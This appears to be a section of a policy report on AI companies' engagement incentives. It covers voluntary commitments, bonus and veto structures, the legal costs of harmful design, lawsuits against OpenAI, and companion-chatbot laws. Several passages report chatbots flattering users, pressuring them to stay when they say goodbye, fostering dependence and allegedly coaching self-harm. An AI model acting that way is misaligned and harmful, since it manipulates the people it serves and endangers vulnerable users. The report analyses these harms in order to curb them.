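OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Outsiders can't measure the delay, because only the company knows how fast it would otherwise have gone, but specific pauses have been reported. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026),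 an AI-assisted summary of the company's later proposals, says OpenAI described pausing training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage.

Lab leaders now describe their situation as much like the one in the two-company table. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, report that executives and researchers increasingly think they can't safely slow down alone and want governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same argument against a national pause, saying China wouldn't pause.

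Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were in talks in September about a joint standards body, according to 李's *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准*, which relays a report by The Information. OpenAI pledges in a policy statement to build voluntary standards with other labs, with or without government support. These proposals mainly concern dangerous capabilities and human control of AI. A body that sets rules on those issues could still leave companies free to compete with products that flatter users and encourage attachment.

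The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers the most severe risks, allows the company to adjust its launch requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to this clause. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly.

The clause makes some sense for dangerous knowledge. If a rival's model already explains how to build a weapon, a company protects fewer people by refusing to explain it. The argument fails for manipulative design, because a chatbot that pleads with its users harms them just as much when a rival's chatbot does the same.

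### Which promises an outsider could check

Several companies have said publicly that they don't want to maximise engagement or manipulate people. Outsiders could detect breaches of some of these commitments much more easily than breaches of others.

| Commitment | Could an outsider tell that the company had broken it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: no advertising in Claude | Yes, if the advertisements carry labels. A hidden payment for a recommendation would be harder to find |
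| Anthropic's constitution for Claude: it should be engaging only as a trusted person who cares about the user is | Partly. Testers can look for flattery and pressure to stay, but can't see the training signals |
| OpenAI: no optimising ChatGPT for time spent | No. This would take access to training signals, team goals and launch records |
| OpenAI: block launches over behaviour even when A/B tests look good | Rarely. The public learns of an overruled objection only if someone discloses it |
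| Microsoft: Copilot isn't chasing engagement or screen time | No, for the same reason as OpenAI's promise about time |
| Google DeepMind: assess models for harmful manipulation under its Frontier Safety Framework | Partly. Outsiders can see whether it publishes results, but not whether they affected a launch |
| Meta: no use of conversations about health, religion or politics to choose advertisements | Partly. Researchers could compare the advertisements shown to many test accounts |

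A commitment's wording also determines what counts as a breach. The Code Orange goal counted daily users, so it didn't break OpenAI's promise about time spent. Google DeepMind's commitment covers only models powerful enough to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, so an ordinary attempt to prolong a chat wouldn't fall under it.

A company that wants people to believe its promise can promise something they can observe. "Our chatbot will accept a goodbye the first time" is much easier to check than a promise to support well-being. Anyone could repeat De Freitas's audit with 200 farewells. If the chatbot never pressured the user to stay, the tester could be 95% confident that the true rate of such pressure under those test conditions was below about 1.5%.

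Checking promises about internal goals requires someone inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and laptops, so that they could monitor safety practices. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). If the companies also let the evaluators read product goals and the records of launch meetings, the evaluators could check the promises about engagement with little extra work.

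We have reason to want such checks. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Curi and colleagues, points to a long history of technology companies saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to work for the opposite. In one case, legal duties may have had more effect than voluntary promises. Fortune reports that OpenAI's April 2025 framework made testing for political disinformation a voluntary consideration instead of a requirement. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework to meet Californian and European requirements, and this one covers harmful manipulation. Political disinformation and harmful manipulation aren't identical categories, so this is only weak evidence that outside rules can restore a test a company has dropped.

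### Who gains from growth, and who can refuse

Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when OpenAI began measuring how often people used ChatGPT, in early 2023, some colleagues asked why it mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure. Meanwhile, the company had hired thousands of people, many from technology firms that compete for users' attention.

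Little is public about how AI labs set bonuses, but invented figures can show the problem. A product manager will receive $50,000 if daily users reach a target. Launching the warmer personality raises the chance of reaching it from 40% to 70%, which is worth $15,000 to the manager on average. There is a 10% chance that serious harm comes to light a year later.

Taking back the bonus in that case only reduces the manager's average gain to $11,500. Eliminating that gain would require a penalty of $150,000, three times the bonus, and few employees would accept such a contract. Tying part of the bonus to harm metrics would help, but someone other than the manager should choose the metrics, because the manager would have a reason to pick ones that rarely move.

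Shares give even safety staff a financial interest in their company's growth. ABC News reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have been heading toward stock market listings that could break records, though OpenAI said it would not go public this year while it continues its safety work.

Pay is therefore a weak safeguard without a veto. OpenAI's tone team could give an opinion on the April 2025 update but couldn't veto it. For the most severe risks, OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, which recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The group's role is only advisory, and the framework it works under wasn't written for flattery or emotional dependence. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that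 the original framework, mostly from 2023, was obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. A new version could also cover flattery and emotional dependence.

Chief executives can reasonably object to giving anyone an absolute veto. A reviewer gets blamed for a harmful launch but not for a useful product that never ships, so they may refuse too often. Letting the chief executive overrule a refusal deals with this, provided the override is recorded. The chief executive would sign a short statement of the reasons, and the board would receive it within a week. Someone outside the product team would decide the reviewer's pay and promotion.

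Staff who can't refuse a launch can still resign. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September 2026 and said publicly that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Coxon was objecting to the race to superintelligence, not to engagement. Resigning can draw attention to a problem, but it also removes one of the people most likely to object to the next launch.

An operator can test its veto before a real launch depends on it. It could add a deliberately flattering model to the candidates, with invented A/B results that make it look like the winner. Because the results are invented, no real user would talk to the model. Only the person running the exercise would know. If the model gets through the launch meeting, the operator can look at who had doubts, whether they raised them, and who overruled them.

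## Weighing the legal and regulatory cost of a harmful design

A reviewer with a veto has a stronger case against a profitable launch if the feature could also cost the company money in court. Suppose the feature would earn *G*, and there is a probability *p* that a court or regulator would make the company pay *C* for it. A company that considers only money will drop the feature only if *p* × *C* is greater than *G*.

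For example, a feature might earn $40 million a year for three years before anyone acts, or $120 million in total. If the company puts the chance of having to pay at 5%, the payment must exceed $2.4 billion to deter it. If the chance rises to 50%, the threshold falls to $240 million. Giving regulators access to launch records can therefore deter as much as a fine ten times larger. Delay weakens the deterrent. If the payment is five years away and the company discounts future money at 10% a year, it must be $3.9 billion to deter as much as $2.4 billion today.

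Robinhood's $7.5 million settlement with Massachusetts came to about 0.4% of the company's 2023 revenue of $1.87 billion, or a day and a half of business. Even if a company were certain to be fined that much, the fine wouldn't deter it from using a prompt that raised revenue by 1% at little expense. But the settlement covered only one state, while the revenue came from the whole country. The settlement cost Robinhood about $15 per Massachusetts account. At that rate, a settlement covering all 23 million of its customers would have cost about $350 million, or 19% of its revenue. States acting together can therefore deter a company even when a single state's fine would be too small.

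A company also can't pay more than it owns. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy while facing several cases, and Americans for Responsible Innovation expects its technology to stay in use under licence. A possible penalty of $2 billion deters a small start-up hardly more than one of $100 million, because either would bankrupt it.

### What Meta has had to pay

In 2026 Meta lost two trials over harm to young users and then settled with nearly every state. The table compares each amount with Meta's 2025 revenue of about $201 billion.

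| Case | Amount | Share of 2025 revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.G.M., Los Angeles jury, March | $6 million, shared with YouTube | 0.003% | Both companies have appealed |
| New Mexico jury, March | $375 million | 0.2% | Meta says it will appeal |
| New Mexico judge, August | $567 million | 0.3% | Meta says it will appeal |
| 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, August | Up to $17.1 billion over ten years | 8.5% | Settled |
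| Texas, August | More than $1 billion | 0.5% | Settled |

K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. According to KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026), jurors awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and found that the companies had acted with malice. They added $3 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused a new trial in June, and Fortune (2026) reports that the companies appealed. The sum is trivial for Meta, but this was a test case for many similar claims, and a thousand such verdicts would cost $6 billion.

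The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) explains how jurors arrived at such a large penalty. They estimated that 75,000 people under 18 had used the platforms because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the risks, and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each. The state had about 180,000 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17.

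Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial without a jury and ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. The state had asked for $3.7 billion (Salvatore, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*, 2026) and received about 15% of that. The judge refused to order a redesign of the recommendation algorithms (PPC Land, 2026), but he did order a limit of 90 hours a month for minors, restrictions on AI chatbots, and warnings, though PBS notes that Meta has no deadline for introducing them.

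New Mexico has about 0.6% of the American population. At the same rate per resident, a nationwide award would have cost Meta about $150 billion. Other courts might have awarded far less, but the comparison helps explain why Meta settled with the other states for about an eighth of that amount 20 days later, in the second week of a federal trial. Lichtenberg (2026) calls the main agreement the biggest payout by a technology company in a single case.

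Meta settled with 29 states without admitting wrongdoing. *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (Deese, 2026) reports that at least $12.1 billion is guaranteed and that the rest depends on whether rivals adopt similar protections. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists the main restrictions for users under 18, including a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit drops to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. This partly solves the problem of one company restraining itself alone, because Meta faces the strictest terms only if its competitors accept similar ones.

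Nobody outside Meta can say whether $18 billion exceeds what the disputed features earned. The company's revenue from 2016 to 2025 was about $1 trillion, so notifications, endless scrolling and the other disputed features would have had to bring in about 1.8% of that to cover the payment. That seems possible if adults are included, but less likely for American teenagers alone. The settlement's auditor, who gets access to company data, systems and staff, may do more than the payment to deter future harmful designs. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) adds that the auditor reports to a committee of attorneys general and that most of the obligations last ten years. A judge signed the agreement the day the parties filed it, according to PPC Land (2026).

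### What each legal route requires

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer-protection law | The company misled people or treated them unfairly | Vague assurances are hard to prove false |
| Product liability | A defective design, or a missing warning, caused an injury | A court may decide that software is a service |
| Negligence | The company took less care than it owed people, and this caused harm | The harm often has several causes |
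| Public nuisance | The company contributed to an unreasonable harm to public health or safety | Few courts have applied it to software |
| A specific statute | The company broke a stated rule | The rule covers only what legislators foresaw |

Consumer-protection law is useful to states because they can win penalties without proving that the product made a particular child ill. It also covers omissions, so a company can't avoid liability by saying nothing about safety. But it mainly punishes companies for misdescribing their products. States would find it harder to penalize an operator that openly announced a manipulative feature, unless they could show that the feature itself was unfair.

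Product liability law targets the design feature itself. In most states, a plaintiff can win without proving carelessness, but often has to show that a safer design was feasible. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that chatbot cases are difficult because nobody programmed the particular reply that did the damage. Plaintiffs can avoid this problem by challenging choices that developers did make, such as switching memory on or keeping a conversation going after a user mentions suicide. Launch records may help them, because a candidate model that flattered users less and lost the A/B test is good evidence that an alternative existed.

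Many claims over these harms would still fail under product liability law. In *De Leon v. DraftKings*, a federal court in New York dismissed claims about addictive betting design because the state's law requires physical injury, according to Mondaq. By that standard, someone who lost sleep, money or a lot of time to a companion chatbot would probably have no case. Product liability therefore covers rare catastrophes better than the more common harm of people using a product more than they want to.

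A negligence claim doesn't depend on whether software is a product. The California judge overseeing K.G.M.'s case had decided years earlier that social media platforms weren't products, and the plaintiffs went ahead with negligence claims. The hard part is proving causation. Judge Biedscheid, deciding the nuisance claim, held that Meta's conduct needed only to be a substantial factor in the harm, even though poverty, violence and other platforms also harm New Mexico's teenagers. He compared the state's young people to an unusually fragile accident victim, whose fragility doesn't excuse the person who caused the accident.

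### Why suits attack design

American companies have strong defences against lawsuits over words. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what other people post, and the First Amendment protects speech. OpenAI won a defamation case in 2025 after ChatGPT falsely named a radio host as a party to a lawsuit (Thyagarajan, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, 2025).

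A claim about design can avoid Section 230 because the company made the feature itself. Judge Biedscheid relied partly on an earlier case about Snapchat, which had combined a filter showing a user's speed with a reward system. The appeals court let that case proceed because the alleged danger came from the app's own features, regardless of what users posted. In K.G.M.'s case, Judge Carolyn Kuhl also ruled that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred the design claims, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

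Chatbot operators have a weaker claim to Section 230 protection because it covers only information that someone else provided, and a chatbot composes its own replies. They may still raise the defense, and an operator that hosts characters written by its users has a better argument than one that wrote the character itself, though the model still generates most of the words.

Free speech is a more serious defence. Character.AI raised it when the mother of Sewell Setzer III sued, arguing that users have a right to receive what its chatbot generates. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", the Daily Journal reports. She also treated the app as a product for claims about specific design features. The parties then settled, so no appeal court reviewed either ruling.

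Design and speech are also harder to separate in a chatbot than in a video app. A court can order a pause between videos without affecting their content, but an order to make a chatbot less agreeable would change the content of its answers. A judge might reasonably hesitate to decide how much agreement is too much. Claims about memory, notifications and obstacles to leaving are safer for plaintiffs because a company can change those features without adopting anyone's opinions.

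### The cases against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes both product liability and negligence claims, so the case could survive a ruling that ChatGPT is a service. The family also tries to show that a safer design was feasible. They argued that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

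That November, OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had not caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company saying that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI also blamed his misuse of the product. His history is directly relevant to whether ChatGPT caused his death. The number of referrals is less persuasive, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then continue a dangerous conversation, and the family alleges that ChatGPT coached him.

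Seven more people or families sued in November 2025. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) brought twelve cases together in February and paused them until a single judge could take over. OpenAI supported bringing the cases together, while the Raines opposed it. The plaintiffs who requested this allege that ChatGPT fostered dependence through memory of intimate details, human mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, insistence on continuing conversations, and constant availability. Experiments so far give much stronger evidence that sycophancy is harmful than that memory is.

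In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, the Daily Journal (2026) reports. The same month, a state judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Neither judge decided whether ChatGPT's design was defective.

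On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges deceptive practices and a public nuisance, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable on the grounds that he chose which features went into production. If he were held liable, that would deter executives more than a larger fine would, because shareholders pay the company's fines. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT's memory, which was on by default, drew users further into conversation, and that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as reliable without mentioning its mistakes. As evidence of those mistakes, it cites a study in which AI assistants got about 45% of answers about the news wrong in some way, but that study covered several assistants and doesn't show how often ChatGPT errs on other subjects.

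Later that month, news broke that a coalition of attorneys general had demanded information from OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) describes the topics only as wide-ranging and reports that the company was cooperating. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the coalition included 42 states, led by New York, and asked about product safety and privacy. Records of retention targets and sycophancy scores would be the most revealing documents the states could obtain, since they would show whether staff knew that a version won users by flattering them.

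On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. The states want money, changes to ChatGPT, and a ban on developing models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can ensure those models are aligned with human values. The last demand has little to do with engagement and makes the suits harder to resolve as consumer cases.

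OpenAI replied that it had built protections for teenagers and wanted rules that applied to the whole industry. According to the Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it’s hurting kids* (2026), the company also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information or practical tasks, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. The figure on purpose is a fair answer to the charge that the product mainly exploits loneliness, but the average isn't, because a small group could still be talking to it for hours. The Associated Press adds that all the incidents in the suits may predate the teen version released in August, which could weaken the case for new restrictions but wouldn't erase liability for earlier harm.

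Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more private suits in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Later that month a couple alleged that ChatGPT had produced a schedule for reducing their daughter's epilepsy medication before she died, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The reported court orders still concern procedure or temporary protection, so a company estimating *p* from these cases has many complaints but no verdicts to use.

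### Rules written for companion chatbots

Legislators have also begun to regulate companion chatbots directly, mostly through warnings and safety procedures.

| Measure | Type of rule | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Warning, safety procedure, some data | Operators must say the chatbot is AI if users could be misled, have a procedure for suicidal users, and remind known minors to take a break every three hours. Annual reports begin in July 2027 |
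| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Warning, safety procedure | Operators must detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to help, and remind everyone that the chatbot isn't human at the start and every three hours |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry, September 2025 | Demand for data | Seven companies had to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm |
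| EU AI Act, prohibitions in force since February 2025 | Ban | Companies may not use manipulative techniques, or exploit age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm |
| China's draft rules of December 2025 | Bans, warning, duty to intervene | Operators could not aim to create dependence or obstruct users from leaving, and would have to remind users to pause after two hours |

SB 243 lets users who suffer harm sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so its cost rises with the number of people affected. New York instead sets a penalty of up to $15,000 a day. A full year of violations would cost at most about $5.5 million, which ChatGPT's advertising earns in about 16 hours at its early December 2026 rate. OpenAI has other reasons to obey the law, but the penalty alone would not deter it from offering a profitable feature.

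Neither state law requires operators to prevent attachment. An early version of SB 243 would have barred unpredictable rewards that encourage heavy use, but legislators removed that provision. Someone can also use a companion heavily without triggering the three-hour reminders. Chatting for two hours and 50 minutes every night adds up to 85 hours a month.

Violating the EU's ban could cost a company far more, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $14 billion for a company of Meta's size. But regulators have to show that a technique distorts people's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm, and a single message pleading with a user to stay may not meet that test. The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act could cover milder designs, but it isn't law yet. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must also apply new liability rules that treat software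 as a product and count medically recognised psychological damage as an injury. An addiction claim that failed in New York might succeed in Europe if a doctor had diagnosed the condition.

China's draft most closely addresses the conduct documented in companion apps because it would forbid operators to obstruct a user who wants to leave. A regulator could check compliance using the method of De Freitas's audit. The draft's ban on aiming to create dependence would be harder to enforce, since a company can say its aim was to be helpful.

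### Choosing between warnings, bans, limits and licences

Gambling regulators have tried most of these tools, and warnings have the weakest record. British slots players were no better at stopping when games had to show them how long they had played and how much they had lost. Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human may do even less, because most already know it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophantic advice swayed people just as much when they believed it came from an AI. Warnings cost little, though, and they help when people lack a fact that would change their decision, such as what an operator does with their conversations.

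Bans on particular features work better. Online slot play became less intense after Britain banned autoplay and fast spins. Bans are easy to enforce because an inspector only has to open the product. But regulators may pick the most visible feature, as Massachusetts did when it banned confetti on a trading app and left price alerts alone. For chatbots, the best candidate for a ban is pressuring users to stay when they try to leave, because an operator can remove this without making the product less useful.

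Limits need more care. A maximum stake directly reduces what a gambler can lose, but an hour with a chatbot may be spent on homework or in a crisis. New Mexico's 90 hours a month averages three hours a day, which is looser than the two hours in Meta's settlement. If OpenAI's figure is right, a two-hour limit on ChatGPT would be at least eight times the average teenager's use, so it would mostly affect the heaviest users. Some of them would be the people most in need of protection, but others would be working on long projects such as a novel. Limits therefore fit companion apps better than general assistants.

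Licensing makes a harmful design riskier for a company because a regulator can demand data and act before anyone has proved an injury. The Gambling Commission could compare spins and stakes across companies only because operators had to supply the data. Losing a licence would also cost a company more than most fines, and the threat works even on a start-up with no money. But licensing every chatbot would burden small developers most and might protect the largest companies from competition. Licensing only companion services above a certain size would avoid much of that burden.

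No American federal law requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care requiring operators to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm to minors and publish their safety tests. This resembles the British Consumer Duty for financial firms. A duty of care covers designs that nobody has thought of yet, unlike a list of banned features, but it leaves companies unsure how much they must do to comply. Adding a few explicit bans would reduce that uncertainty.

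### Where these rules could do harm

People may move to unlicensed services if a rule restricts the licensed ones. British slots players apparently didn't after the 2021 changes, but switching chatbots is easier than finding an illegal casino, and anyone with a decent computer can run an open model that no operator supervises. Americans for Responsible Innovation itself warns that teenagers may drift to apps with fewer safeguards. The risk depends on which features a rule removes. Few people would change apps because theirs stopped pressing them to stay when they said goodbye, but many might if it stopped offering romantic roleplay.

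Rules can also treat adults as if they couldn't run their own lives. Meta's settlement mostly avoids this by covering only minors and letting parents lift the main limits. For adults, a default they can change usually respects their choices better than a ban.

Liability can make useful products worse. An operator may pay heavily when a conversation about suicide ends in a death but earns nothing extra when the conversation prevents one. The safest legal course is therefore to end such conversations immediately, which could abandon people who have nobody else to talk to at that moment. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill restricting companion chatbots for children in 2025 over a related concern, arguing that it could amount to a total ban on their use by minors. Legislators could reduce the problem by protecting operators from liability if they follow a tested crisis procedure.

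Lawsuits may also blame a product before there is good evidence that it caused the harm. At the worldwide rate of about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in 2025 would have died by suicide within a year even if the product had no effect. Many would have left conversations that looked damning in court. If ChatGPT raised the risk by 1%, it would cause about 720 additional deaths a year. Individual cases could not reveal that increase, even if transcripts showed that the chatbot behaved badly toward a particular person. Measuring how many people a design harms requires comparing large groups.

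Judge Biedscheid went beyond such comparisons. He held that Meta's practices would very probably increase anxiety, depression and lost sleep among teenagers, although he had no evidence on how many would otherwise have been well. That is a lot of weight to place on a prediction in a $567 million case, but internal documents supported parts of it. In one, Meta's researchers estimated that 7.4% of teenagers on Instagram used the app at hours that probably cut into their sleep.

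Operators have little ground to complain about missing evidence, because they hold the data and can run the trials. A court could reasonably demand more of a company that never measured harm than of one that ran a large enough trial and published the result. If courts instead punish only the companies whose files contain a warning, lawyers will advise their clients not to look for harm. A rule that requires companies to measure harm removes that choice. It also gives a company that has found no harm better evidence to show a jury than its users' average of 15 minutes a day.
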